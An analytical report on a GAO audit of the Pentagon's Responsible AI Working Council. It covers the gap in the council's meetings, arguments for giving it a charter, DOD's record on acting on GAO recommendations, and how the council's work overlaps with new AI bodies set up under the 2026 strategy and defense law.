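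Other possible causes were the CDAO's staff shortage, its reorganization, and the change of administration. Confusion over the CDAO's responsibilities, which the DoD Inspector General had described, could also have caused coordination problems like the Joint Staff's, even if the council had been meeting.

The identical totals may also partly reflect record-keeping. If the leads had no meetings to report progress at, the CDAO may not have learned about everything they finished. A small staff may also have stopped updating the list. In that case, the gap would have harmed the CDAO's knowledge of the Pathway more than the work itself.

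The completion dates of the individual lines of effort would help distinguish between these explanations. If work assigned to a single office continued while work shared among several offices stopped, the council's absence would look more important. If both stopped, a shortage of staff or a change in priorities would be more likely. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of work.

There is no evidence that the gap made any AI system less safe. The council did not test or approve systems, so any effect on safety would have been indirect, for example if one component adopted weaker oversight because it had not heard about another's experience. Such an effect might take years to appear, and the CDAO was poorly equipped to detect it. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the office tracked completed lines of effort but had not developed metrics for how Responsible AI itself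 was being implemented. Without the adoption measures the Pathway had called for, neither the CDAO nor GAO could compare the department's practice before, during and after the gap.

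## What would a charter add, and would it keep the council meeting?

A charter could give the council a chair, a meeting schedule and a way of making decisions, none of which the 2021 memorandum set. It would make another long gap more noticeable and harder to excuse. But it probably wouldn't keep the council meeting if the CDAO's leaders lost interest. The few comparable cases suggest that leaders' interest matters more than a charter.

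### GAO's argument

CDAO officials told GAO's auditors that the council had resumed meeting in August 2025. But the council had no charter setting its roles, responsibilities or meeting frequency, so GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again", as Bot Mutiny reported.

This conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that a charter would have made the first gap less likely. CDAO officials blamed competing priorities, not the lack of a charter. Both explanations could be true, because a busy office can more easily postpone a meeting that no document requires. A charter would help only if it made the meeting harder to postpone.

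The council restarted without a charter, so it clearly doesn't need one to meet. GAO's narrower point is that without a charter, the council meets only as long as whoever runs the CDAO wants it to.

### The standard behind the argument

GAO most likely took its standard from its 2023 guide, *Government Performance Management*, which lists eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies or between parts of one agency. One of the eight is to clarify roles and responsibilities, which is close to the wording of the 2026 recommendation. GAO had also judged DOD's AI work against its collaboration practices in a 2022 audit. It found that DOD had followed them in part, for example by identifying leaders, but had not finished the guidance and agreements that would define each organization's role.

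Under the practice on roles, GAO asks whether participants know who does what and have agreed on how to make decisions. For the council, that would mean deciding who calls a meeting, who prepares it and who acts on the result.

Under a separate practice on written agreements, GAO asks whether the participants have documented what they agreed, "if appropriate", and whether they have a way to monitor and update the document. It argues that formal documents can strengthen commitment and accountability, but accepts that "Not all collaborative arrangements need formal written guidance or agreements". Colleagues who meet every week, for example, may work well without any.

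That exception fits the council less well. The office that runs the council has changed leaders several times since 2021, and GAO considers documents especially useful when leaders change because they provide consistency.

GAO applies the practice strictly. In 2021, the Departments of State and Commerce signed a memorandum of understanding on their work for US businesses abroad. GAO was satisfied with it because it recorded their decisions on leadership, resources and roles and explained how to update the document. For one joint program, however, the departments relied on diplomatic cables that described their roles only broadly and included no method for updating them, so GAO recommended that they add one. The memorandum that created the council would fail the same test, since it has no updating procedure and still gives the work to JAIC.

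None of the questions that GAO lists under the eight practices is about how often a group meets. GAO presumably added meeting frequency to its recommendation because of the gap. GAO drew the practices from its earlier work, research literature and interviews with nine specialists and six award-winning federal executives. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but GAO did not compare groups with and without charters, so the guide doesn't show how much a charter would reduce the risk of a lapse.

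### DOD's rules for internal committees

DOD Instruction 5105.18, *DoD Intergovernmental and Intragovernmental Committee Management Program* (2009), sets rules for councils and working groups made up of officials. It applies if the Office of the Secretary of Defense or the head of a DOD component ordered the group's creation and the group operates for at least 12 months. The Responsible AI Working Council appears to fit that description.

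The Instruction doesn't require a charter and sets no minimum number of meetings. It deals mainly with starting, supporting and ending committees:

- Officials may create a committee only if existing organizations can't do its work.
- Senior officials must give a committee adequate support, which may include money, staff and access to key decision makers.
- They must keep a list of committees that operate for more than 12 months.
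- They must end a committee that has finished its work, become obsolete or lost its functions to another body, or that costs more than it is worth.

So the CDAO didn't break this Instruction by leaving the council without a charter. Its duty to provide "adequate" support is more awkward for the office because it applied throughout the gap, but the word is so vague that a breach would be hard to show. A charter that committed a named office to helping with a set number of meetings would be much easier to check.

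The 2025 reorganization also seems to have changed who must give the council this support. The Instruction assigns the duty to the under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and certain other officials who report directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The CDAO no longer reports directly to either, so it now appears that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must either support the council or end it.

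The Army applies the same Instruction more strictly. *Army Regulation 15–1* (2026), which took effect on 1 June 2026, requires the sponsor of an Army-wide committee to submit a charter based on a 14-item template. The items include the committee's mission, its members, the official it advises, the estimated number of meetings a year and the office that provides administrative support. The sponsor must also estimate the staff time and money the committee will use. The charter lasts up to three years, and to renew it the sponsor must explain how the committee has benefited the Army.

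These rules apply only to committees that the Army sponsors, so they don't bind the council. According to the U.S. Army's official page, *Army Intergovernmental and Intragovernmental Committee Management Program*, committees operate under "charters or policies", and the policies can be regulations, DOD issuances or statutes. The document's contents therefore matter more than whether it is called a charter.

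The Army's safeguards would probably not have exposed the council's gap. Under the Army's rules, a committee must meet at least once every 12 months, which is longer than the gap lasted. Sponsors review their committees once a year, and a central office asks them by 31 December to confirm which ones exist. In December 2024 the council had missed two meetings at most, and by December 2025 it was meeting again. A charter would need to require more frequent meetings to catch a gap like this.

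### Comparing the 2021 memorandum with a charter

The nearest thing the council has to a charter is the Department of Defense memorandum of May 2021. Here is how it compares with the usual contents of one:

| Clause | In the 2021 memorandum | What a charter would need to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "input and coordination across the Department", with tasks due in 2021 | A continuing purpose, such as resolving problems between components |
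| Authority | The Deputy Secretary's order, with JAIC's director coordinating the work | The CDAO in place of JAIC, and any right to request information from components |
| Chair | Not named | A specific post, and a deputy who can call meetings |
| Members | 16 entries, at the level of colonel or equivalent; JAIC approves additions | The components' Responsible AI leads, and someone other than JAIC to approve additions |
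| Decision rule | None | Consensus or a vote, and a way to refer disputes upward |
| Meeting frequency | None | A maximum interval between meetings |
| Reporting line | Recipients for some of the products, but no permanent one for the council | The reporting chain in the Pathway, adjusted for the CDAO's move in 2025 |
| Review date | None, although Hicks called the council "initial" | A date by which an official must renew, change or end the council |

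The membership list is the most complete part of the memorandum and would need the least revision. References to JAIC are also easy to correct. CDAO officials already act as JAIC's successors, so changing the name would have little practical effect.

The missing clauses matter more. If the Joint Staff brought the working council a stalled task that two components each believed belonged to the other, the members could discuss it, but without a decision rule, a single objection might be enough to leave it unresolved. A charter could let the chair, or any three members, send a dispute to the governing council if the working council hasn't settled it by its next meeting. The Pathway describes such a route but doesn't specify what would start a referral.

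A review date would also be useful because DOD's rules require officials to end a committee whose functions another body has taken over, and other bodies in the department now work on AI. To write a charter, someone would have to explain why the council is still needed, and might conclude that it isn't. If officials then closed the council openly, the components would at least know to look for help elsewhere, which they did not learn from the unannounced gap.

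### The CDAO's own charter

According to GAO, the CDAO issued its own charter in November 2024, meeting one of the Pathway's conditions for making the council permanent. The office therefore had a good opportunity to formalize the council just as it was letting the meetings lapse. A second document, defining the components' roles in AI work, had still not been issued by August 2025.

That month DOD ordered an update of the CDAO's charter to reflect the office's new position. A year later officials were still coordinating both documents and expected to finish by April 2027. If the CDAO waits for them before writing the council's charter, the council could go another winter without one.

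The CDAO has no obvious need to wait before issuing a charter. The Pathway calls for one that the CDAO itself approves, which should take less time than a department-wide directive. The CDAO could issue it under its existing authority and amend the reporting line later. Members' offices and lawyers would still want to review a draft, and even a short document would take a small staff away from other work.

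### A committee with a schedule set by law

Congress has since created a DOD committee on AI with a much clearer mandate. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, requires the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's job is to prepare the department for AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

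The law settles most of the points that Hicks left open for the council. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires on 31 December 2027, so the committee would need a new mandate to continue under the law. But like the 2021 memorandum, the law has no rule for how members reach decisions.

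Under the same three-month limit, the council would have missed two or three meetings during the gap. It would have first breached the limit by the end of March 2025, at least four months before meetings resumed. A member could then have pointed to a specific missed deadline instead of wondering whether the next invitation was just late.

But it's hard to tell from outside whether the steering committee is keeping to its schedule. According to the legal commentary *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), no public material showed whether the committee existed or had met as of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline to create it. DOD may still have met the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. A schedule alone therefore makes a lapse visible mainly to the members.

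The commentary identifies other weaknesses that a charter for the council could easily share. The law gives the steering committee no staff or budget of its own. The committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due, depending on when it first convenes. Its senior members could also delegate the work to less powerful subordinates, who might satisfy Congress with a report but put off the difficult disagreements. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise" unless its leaders put real effort into it.

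By contrast, another section of the same law has the CDAO lead a team to assess AI models and requires DOD to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of major milestones, starting with the team's creation. These briefings give Congress regular occasions to ask questions. A charter could do something similar on a smaller scale by having the chair send the governing council a short note after each meeting, or an explanation if the meeting didn't happen.

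### Evidence from other councils

DOD's Defense Business Council, which oversees efforts to improve the department's business operations, offers some evidence that charters help. In its 2023 letter on *DOD Priority Recommendations*, GAO counted the council's charter among three actions that had helped "institutionalize and sustain" collaboration on reform, along with a framework for reporting on reforms and guidance on common definitions. GAO was explaining why it considered a recommendation fulfilled, so this shows that it valued the charter, but not that the charter caused the council to meet more often.

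An earlier GAO audit suggests that the wording of a charter matters too. The trade publication Inside Defense reported in *GAO on DOD business transformation* that, since October 2015, the Defense Business Council had most often discussed the certification and approval of business systems and had not discussed the military departments' performance on business transformation. GAO found that the council's charter did not specifically make it responsible for monitoring that performance. The members might have neglected the subject even with a clearer charter, but the omission made it easier to neglect. If the Responsible AI council's charter set only a meeting schedule, the council could likewise meet regularly without ever discussing the components' unresolved problems.

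The best test of GAO's argument would be a DOD body that had a charter with a meeting schedule and stopped meeting anyway. The closest parallel, though inexact, is the Joint Requirements Council, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2003 to help its agencies coordinate major purchases. The council identified some overlapping investments, but senior managers paid it little attention and it stopped meeting in 2006, according to GAO findings reported by Defense Daily. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson revived it in 2014. The case shows that a council can stop meeting when senior managers take little interest, but it can't show whether a charter would prevent this, because it is unclear whether the original council had one.

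After the Secretary revived the council, GAO called its new structure and approach "sound", while recommending that the department add its chief information officer's office as a principal member. But in another review, GAO found that the department's leaders, whom the council was supposed to advise, had not met with it since 2015, as MeriTalk reported. So a good design and the Secretary's decision to bring the council back did not hold those leaders' attention for long.

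### What a schedule could change

A charter wouldn't fill the Responsible AI Division's vacancies, but meetings take fairly little staff time. Four half-day meetings a year for 20 people would take about 40 working days, spread across all the members' offices. The CDAO would need more time to prepare agendas and follow up, which a charter could reduce by rotating the work among members. The Army's template requires a sponsor to estimate this time in advance, so that officials can see whether they are promising more than their staff can deliver.

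Leaders' interest is harder to supply, but a required schedule would help a little. Without one, no meeting is ever late, and the council can lapse without anyone deciding to stop it. Under a three-month rule, someone has to cancel or miss a specific meeting, and if the charter names a chair, that person must explain why. Members can complain before a year has passed, and an auditor can compare the calendar with the charter instead of relying on officials' memories of when the meetings stopped.

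How much a requirement to explain missed meetings would matter depends on who receives the explanation. If the CDAO approves the charter, as the Pathway proposed, the same office that let the meetings lapse could change the schedule or ignore it. It would be better for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to approve the charter, because the CDAO would then have to answer to a superior for missed meetings. The Under Secretary could still decide that other work came first, but the components would know who had made that decision.

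## What did GAO recommend, and has the Pentagon acted on it?

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council. DOD agreed by email but had not issued one by 22 October 2026, the date of the latest public information, and has not said when it will. DOD's record on earlier AI recommendations suggests that it will probably issue a charter, though it could take until 2028.

### The charter recommendation

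GAO addressed the recommendation to the Secretary of Defense, but the CDAO must issue the charter, as Bot Mutiny reported. In its report summary, GAO asks the CDAO to "define roles, responsibilities, and meeting frequency" for the forum.

The CDAO apparently has to write the charter, not just approve one. No public account of the audit mentions a draft. Bot Mutiny's summary of the recommendation uses the verb "issue" and EconoTimes's uses "establish", and neither implies that a draft was ready. In 2022, when officials were already developing guidance on who does what in AI work, GAO asked DOD to "finalize and issue" it. GAO might well have used the same phrase for the charter if the CDAO had shown the auditors a draft. The CDAO may have started one since the audit.

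A two-page memorandum setting out roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule could satisfy the recommendation. GAO's summary doesn't include a requirement for a way of making decisions, a review date or approval by anyone above the CDAO, so DOD could fully comply and still have a weak charter.

GAO also recommended that the CDAO address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division, where seven of ten positions were vacant. Both recommendations repeat earlier DOD plans. The department's 2022 Pathway called for the council's charter, and the first of its 64 lines of effort was to "fully staff" the CDAO's Responsible AI office.

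### DOD's reply

According to Bot Mutiny, GAO said DOD's email indicated "concurrence with both of our recommendations". Agencies usually see a GAO report before publication and can object to it, so DOD had read the recommendations before 14 October and chose not to dispute them. The email does not indicate how or when DOD will act. EconoTimes reported on 24 October that GAO listed both recommendations as open, with no completion date.

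A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that DOD had carried out neither recommendation as of 22 October. NPR asked the Pentagon when it planned to make the changes and got no response. GAO's report had been out for only eight days, so it was too soon to call DOD late in responding. But the Pathway had called for a charter more than four years earlier, and the council had been meeting again for 14 months without one.

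In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it unacceptable that the Pentagon ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", NPR reported. NPR's account doesn't mention the council. A charter could help with Hegseth's complaint if it made the council settle problems faster, but officials who took the speech as a call for fewer committees would have little reason to hurry to write one.

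### What DOD must do now that it has agreed

An agency that agrees with a GAO recommendation does not have to act on it, although agencies often do act once GAO has reported an issue to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026). The law does require the agency to provide an explanation.

Section 720 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires the head of an agency to submit a written statement on each GAO recommendation within 180 days of the report. For the charter recommendation, the deadline is 12 April 2027. The statement goes to GAO, the main oversight committee in each chamber, and the committees responsible for the program, which here would include the armed services committees. DOD must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its first budget request after the 180 days end.

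The statement has to cover action "taken or planned", so DOD could comply by writing that the CDAO intends to issue a charter. Congress added the words "or planned" in 2017, and in 2019 it extended the deadline from 60 days to 180. The section sets no penalty for a late or vague statement and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

A stricter requirement applies to public GAO recommendations that have been open for at least a year. The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) requires agencies to list each one in their annual budget justifications. If an agency has decided not to carry out a recommendation, it must justify the decision in detail. If it has decided to carry it out, it must give a timeline, where practicable, only if it determines that the recommendation has "clear budget implications". A charter costs almost nothing, so DOD could list that recommendation year after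 year without a date. Leaving out a date for the staffing recommendation would be harder because filling positions costs money.

These are the main dates to watch:

| Date | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| End of March 2027 | DOD's target for carrying out an earlier recommendation on assigning responsibility for its AI workforce |
| April 2027 | DOD's target for finishing guidance on the components' roles in AI work |
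| 12 April 2027 | Last day for DOD's written statement on the charter and staffing recommendations |
| 14 October 2027 | The two recommendations become a year old |
| Early 2028, if the budget is on time | First budget justification that must list them, if they are still open |

GAO also does its own checks, but it can be slow to update its public notes on a recommendation's status. For the guidance on roles, it recorded updates from DOD in September 2024, August 2025 and August 2026, about once a year. If the CDAO issued a charter, GAO's website might still list the recommendation as open for some months.

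### The 2022 recommendations on strategy and collaboration

DOD's past behavior is a better guide than its email. In March 2022, GAO made seven recommendations about DOD's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and the way its components work together. DOD agreed with all seven, and GAO has since closed six as implemented:

| What GAO asked for | What DOD did | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI strategies with all the features of a comprehensive strategy | Issued a new data and AI strategy in November 2023 | Closed |
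| A documented procedure for reviewing the AI strategy | Set out an annual review in guidance of March 2024 | Closed |
| A plan for compiling the AI inventory and its budget data | Gave the White House budget office a roadmap after October 2023 | Closed |
| Defined outcomes and performance indicators for AI work | Included outcomes in the 2023 strategy and a process for measuring them in the 2024 guidance | Closed |
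| A plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI | Merged key parts into another platform, then dropped the Foundation in favor of alternatives | Closed |
| Common terminology for AI | Issued a CDAO memorandum on 1 September 2023 | Closed |
| Guidance and agreements on the components' roles in AI collaboration | Issued the CDAO's own charter in November 2024, but not the directive on components' roles | Open |

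Six out of seven is better than the usual rate GAO reports, which is about 75% over four years. But the quickest of the dated documents, the memorandum on terminology, came out 17 months after GAO's report. The CDAO could issue that memorandum itself, and it could do the same with the council's charter. If the charter takes as long, it would appear in March 2028.

The guidance on roles is the least encouraging precedent for the council's charter because its subject is the most similar. The CDAO's charter came out only a month later than officials expected, but the directive on the components' roles was still unfinished in August 2026. If DOD meets its April 2027 target, it will have taken five years to carry out the recommendation.

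The council's charter should need less negotiation than that directive, so its timeline will probably be closer to the terminology memorandum's. It could take longer if the CDAO decides to finish the directive first.

Outside pressure seems to have helped with the inventory. CDAO officials told GAO they would have a roadmap by the end of 2022, but the one GAO accepted came later, after the White House budget office asked DOD for a plan to capture its AI investments. No similar request for the council's charter is publicly known.

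GAO has also been fairly flexible about how agencies carry out its advice. It recommended a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, but closed the recommendation after DOD stopped supporting that platform, because the alternatives met the same needs. By the same reasoning, GAO might accept a section on the council in a broader directive. It might even accept a different forum replacing the council, if the CDAO defined its members, their duties and how often they met.

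The six closures warrant caution because nearly all the documents behind them date from 2022 to 2024, under the previous administration and before the CDAO lost its direct line to the Deputy Secretary. The exception is a September 2025 memo confirming to GAO that DOD had dropped the Joint Common Foundation platform and moved to alternatives.

The other reason is that a closed recommendation may show only that a document exists. GAO closed the recommendation on common terminology because of the September 2023 memorandum, but later wrote in its notes on the AI workforce that DOD's plans "continue to use inconsistent terms". Similarly, the CDAO could issue the council's charter and GAO could close that recommendation, yet the members could stop meeting a year later.

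### The 2023 recommendations on the AI workforce

DOD has done worse at following GAO's advice about its AI workforce. In December 2023, GAO reported that DOD could not fully identify who was in that workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had defined AI "work roles", which are sets of tasks that require particular knowledge and skills. But it had not entered these roles in its personnel data systems, so it couldn't assess its current workforce or forecast what it would need.

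GAO made three recommendations, and DOD partially agreed with them, offering revisions. It sent GAO a plan for carrying them out in August 2024, about eight months after the report:

- GAO asked the CDAO to assign responsibility for the remaining steps in defining and identifying the workforce. DOD planned new guidance and a manager in each component for data and AI occupations, and expected to finish by the end of March 2027. The recommendation is open.
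- GAO asked the CDAO for a timeline for those steps. DOD planned to code the work roles by September 2026, but said that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. This is open too.
- GAO asked the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness to bring DOD's main personnel plan into line with its other plans on AI. DOD issued a better-aligned plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, with pilot projects for hiring people with AI skills, and GAO counts the recommendation as partially addressed.

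As of September 2025, DOD had sent GAO nothing further on any of the three recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO still described its workforce recommendations as open in May 2026. The target date for coding the work roles has since passed, and there is no public information on whether DOD met it.

The plan reached GAO roughly two months after the 180-day mark for the 2023 report. DOD may have sent Congress the required statement separately and on time, but the delay suggests that a detailed plan for the charter could easily come after the 12 April 2027 deadline.

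Most of this work is harder than writing a charter because it involves personnel systems across the department and, by DOD's account, extra funding. It is a better guide to how DOD might handle the staffing recommendation. DOD agreed to address the Responsible AI Division's needs, although CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies. DOD could still meet those needs in another way, such as by borrowing staff from elsewhere in the CDAO, but it has not said publicly what it will do.

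Even when DOD fully agrees with GAO's recommendations, it does not always act on them quickly. In 2023, GAO made four recommendations that DOD and the three military departments write guidance on buying AI. DOD agreed, but GAO lists the one that involves the CDAO as only partially addressed.

### Why the charter might wait

The charter is a small item among GAO's open recommendations, which number more than 5,000 across the government, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO has marked about 450 of them as priorities because they would have an especially large effect. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 79 priority recommendations for DOD as of May 2025, on matters such as military readiness. DOD had implemented 15 of the previous year's 90.

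Senior officials who want to improve DOD's standing with GAO would probably start with those. But the charter is one of the easiest recommendations to carry out, so an office that wants to show progress may choose it.

### GAO's request to Congress

GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI, which Bot Mutiny identifies as the ones on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The suggestion does not cover the two recommendations of October 2026, so Congress could follow it in full without requiring a charter for the council. GAO presumably wants to give DOD a chance to act on the new recommendations first.

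The likely reason for the request is how long DOD has taken. When GAO published its report, the recommendation on the components' roles had been open for four and a half years, and the recommendations on the workforce for nearly three. GAO had followed up repeatedly and had no stronger measure of its own left, but Congress does. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can call agency officials to hearings or pass a law based on a recommendation.

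A law could require DOD to carry out GAO's recommendations by a set date. That might be enough for the guidance on roles, because DOD already has drafts in coordination and mainly needs to finish them. The workforce recommendations are more difficult. If DOD really lacks the money to code its work roles, a law that provided no funding would impose a deadline without fixing the shortage.

Either measure would also help the council indirectly. Clear guidance on roles would reduce disputes among its members over who is responsible for what, and a reliable record of who has AI skills would help the CDAO find staff for the Responsible AI Division.

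The request was published in mid-October, which is late for the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill. Congress usually settles this annual bill in December, after the armed services committees have written their versions earlier in the year. The fiscal 2028 bill would be an easier place to take up the request. By the time the committees draft it, they should have DOD's written statement on the charter and know whether the department met its April 2027 target for the guidance on roles.

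## What work is left for the council under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy?

A charter must state what the council is for, and the 2021 memorandum no longer settles that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in January 2026. He and Congress have together ordered five new bodies that deal with AI policy or obstacles to adopting AI. One of these, a team for assessing AI models, has much the same job as the council. The council could still track what happens when the department waives its own rules, and bring in lawyers, testers and privacy officials, whom Congress did not name as members of that team.

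### Responsible AI in the January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026, and the Department of War (2026) released it three days later. It is a six-page memorandum on becoming an "AI-first" force, and one paragraph concerns Responsible AI. That paragraph contains three main instructions:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI.
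- The department must use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. These policies are the terms in which AI companies forbid certain uses of their products. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had until 8 July 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. This instruction has no deadline.

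The strategy does not define Responsible AI, but Hegseth did in a speech the same week. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the term now means objectively truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. Hegseth said the definition took effect immediately.

The five ethical principles, the six tenets, the Pathway and the council do not appear in the strategy. Hegseth did not cancel them there either, so they presumably still apply where they don't conflict with it. The CDAO was still counting completed lines of effort under the Pathway in April 2026, three months later. Here is how the strategy compares with the 2021 tenets:

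| Tenet | In the 2026 strategy | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Changed | Monthly reports on how fast projects move, and a board that can waive requirements |
| Warfighter trust | Partly kept | Quick feedback from users, but nothing on real-time monitoring or on measuring an algorithm's confidence |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Changed | New criteria for buying AI, including a vendor's ability to get its latest model into use within 30 days of public release |
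| Requirements validation | Not mentioned | – |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Partly kept | Work with allies and industry, but nothing on global norms |
| AI workforce | Partly kept | Faster hiring of AI specialists, but nothing on expertise in Responsible AI |

The tenet on requirements needs rewriting regardless of the new policy's merits. It called for including Responsible AI in the joint requirements that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves. Hegseth said in the speech that the department had scrapped the old requirements process and that the Oversight Council now ranks operational problems.

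Hegseth rejected only one of the five principles by name, "equitable." That principle is about reducing unintended bias, which is closer to the new policy than his speech suggests. For example, a target recognition model that was trained on desert images and makes more mistakes in snow has an unintended bias, and it would also fail Hegseth's own test of factual accuracy.

The status of the reliability principle is less clear. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding. But a second memorandum of the same date, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), endorses "continuous test and evaluation". The department apparently still wants testing but doesn't want it to delay releases.

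### Speed and trust

Hegseth argues for speed because, in his view, military AI is a race and the side that learns and updates fastest will win. In the speech where he complained about slow "committee cycles", he also said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

"Alignment" in that last phrase could mean getting an AI system to do what people intend, as it does in AI research, or getting everyone to agree, as it usually does in an office. Hegseth used the word just after complaining about committees, so he may have meant the second, in which case he was arguing against the kind of work the council does. He also criticized councils that "coordinated but never decided". That description fits the Responsible AI Working Council fairly well, because it has colonels as members and no rule for making decisions.

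Officials have since offered some evidence that speed has benefits. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that more than 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, in its first five months. *On Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026) also describes how an Army corps used it to write an exercise order in six weeks with nine writers, a task that had previously taken six to nine months. At the same hearing, the current CDAO, Cameron Stanley, credited AI with cutting the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives no error rates for these systems, and Michael gave none for the order, so the figures show that people used AI quickly but not how well it worked.

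GAO also wants troops to adopt AI quickly, and argues that the department must develop it responsibly so that troops can adopt it with confidence. The Pathway made the same claim in 2022, saying that trust speeds up adoption by overcoming hesitancy.

The two sides mainly disagree about what holds adoption back. Waiving requirements will help if the main obstacle is paperwork, but waiving tests could make things worse if the obstacle is distrust among users. The popularity of GenAI.mil suggests that distrust is not much of an obstacle for office work, where a person can check a draft before sending it. It is weaker evidence about a tool that picks out targets, since a soldier may have only seconds to check the result and may stop using the tool after a few bad ones. GAO cites no comparison of adoption rates for systems with more and less thorough safeguards, so its claim is plausible but untested.

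GAO's survey shows that the old policy left a lot undone. Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified operational risks. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, as EconoTimes reported. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these gaps. The survey predates the 2026 strategy, so the strategy did not cause them.

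### The standing of the tenets

The tenets rest only on a memorandum, though GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that the department had "signaled" that people should implement them. The strategy is also a memorandum, but it is newer and comes from the Secretary, while the tenets come from a Deputy Secretary. An official would have good reason to follow the strategy where the two conflict.

The strategy also weakens the tenets indirectly. Under it, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Those requirements presumably include the tenets, the Pathway and the council's charter. For example, if the charter required components to report certain problems to the council, the board could waive that duty.

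Congress could give some of this policy a firmer legal basis. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, draft defense bills for fiscal year 2027 would have the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous systems and military AI, but their final passage is uncertain.

### Other bodies that work on AI policy

Three of the new bodies come from the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026. The most important for the council is the model assessment team in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) also requires a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI safely. The third body is the AI Futures Steering Committee.

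| Body | Task | Authority | Relation to the council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDAO's Policy Branch | Write and adjust AI policy, and check use cases against it | Works under the CDAO, who leads on AI policy | Council members could supply cases and comment on drafts |
| CDAO's Capabilities and Development Branch | Collect and share lessons from across the department | No separate power over components is publicly known | Overlaps with the council's exchange of practices |
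| Barrier Removal Board | Remove obstacles to AI every month | Can waive non-statutory requirements and refer problems upward | The council could track waivers and suggest other safeguards |
| CTO Action Group | Serve as the senior forum on innovation | Helps the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering make decisions | Could settle disputes that the council can't |
| Model assessment team (section 1533) | Create a standard way to assess AI models, and ways for components to collaborate | Sets department-wide guidelines under a law | The largest overlap |
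| Sandbox task force (section 1534) | Identify shared needs and make existing sandboxes easier to use | Can streamline security approvals where possible | A small overlap |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | Plan for AI more advanced than any existing system, including ethical guardrails | The Deputy Secretary is a co-chair | It looks ahead, while the council deals with current systems |

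The strategy also required each service chief and combatant commander to name an AI Integration Lead within 30 days, who would develop AI alongside new ways of fighting. These leads have no stated duty to promote Responsible AI, but a component could give one person both jobs. That would save time, though deadlines for new projects could crowd out the Responsible AI work.

Congress required three bodies, two of them by 1 April 2026, and it isn't clear how many are running. Stanley's statement to Congress six weeks after that date mentions none of the three, nor the council or the tenets. This is only weak evidence that the bodies aren't running, because a statement about achievements might leave out a committee that had only just started work.

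### Where the council overlaps, and where it doesn't

The model assessment team must "establish mechanisms for collaboration between components" on developing, testing and deploying AI models. It must also write guidelines for evaluating future models and include compliance with ethical principles, which the law does not specify, in its assessment framework. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied to keep the provision, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the team puts oversight of Responsible AI on a "durable institutional footing". If a charter described the council only as the place where components collaborate on Responsible AI, the council would duplicate the team's work, which could be grounds for closing it under DOD's committee rules.

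The two bodies would have different members, however. The team has seats for AI chiefs and chief information officers from every combatant command, whereas Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on the council's 2021 list. That list also included the General Counsel, the Inspector General, the privacy and civil liberties office and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress did not give any of them seats on the team, though the Secretary can add them. Until that happens, the council is the more natural place for a program office to put a question to a lawyer and a tester together.

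The law also limits mandatory assessments to "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Systems still used only for research or testing are exempt. The department would therefore not have to assess a targeting aid with 200 users, however dangerous its mistakes. The council could review smaller systems like this one, and those still in research or testing.

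Components could also use the council to agree on interim practices. They are already buying and deploying AI, but the team's framework isn't due until 1 June 2027, and the assessments of major systems aren't due until the start of 2028.

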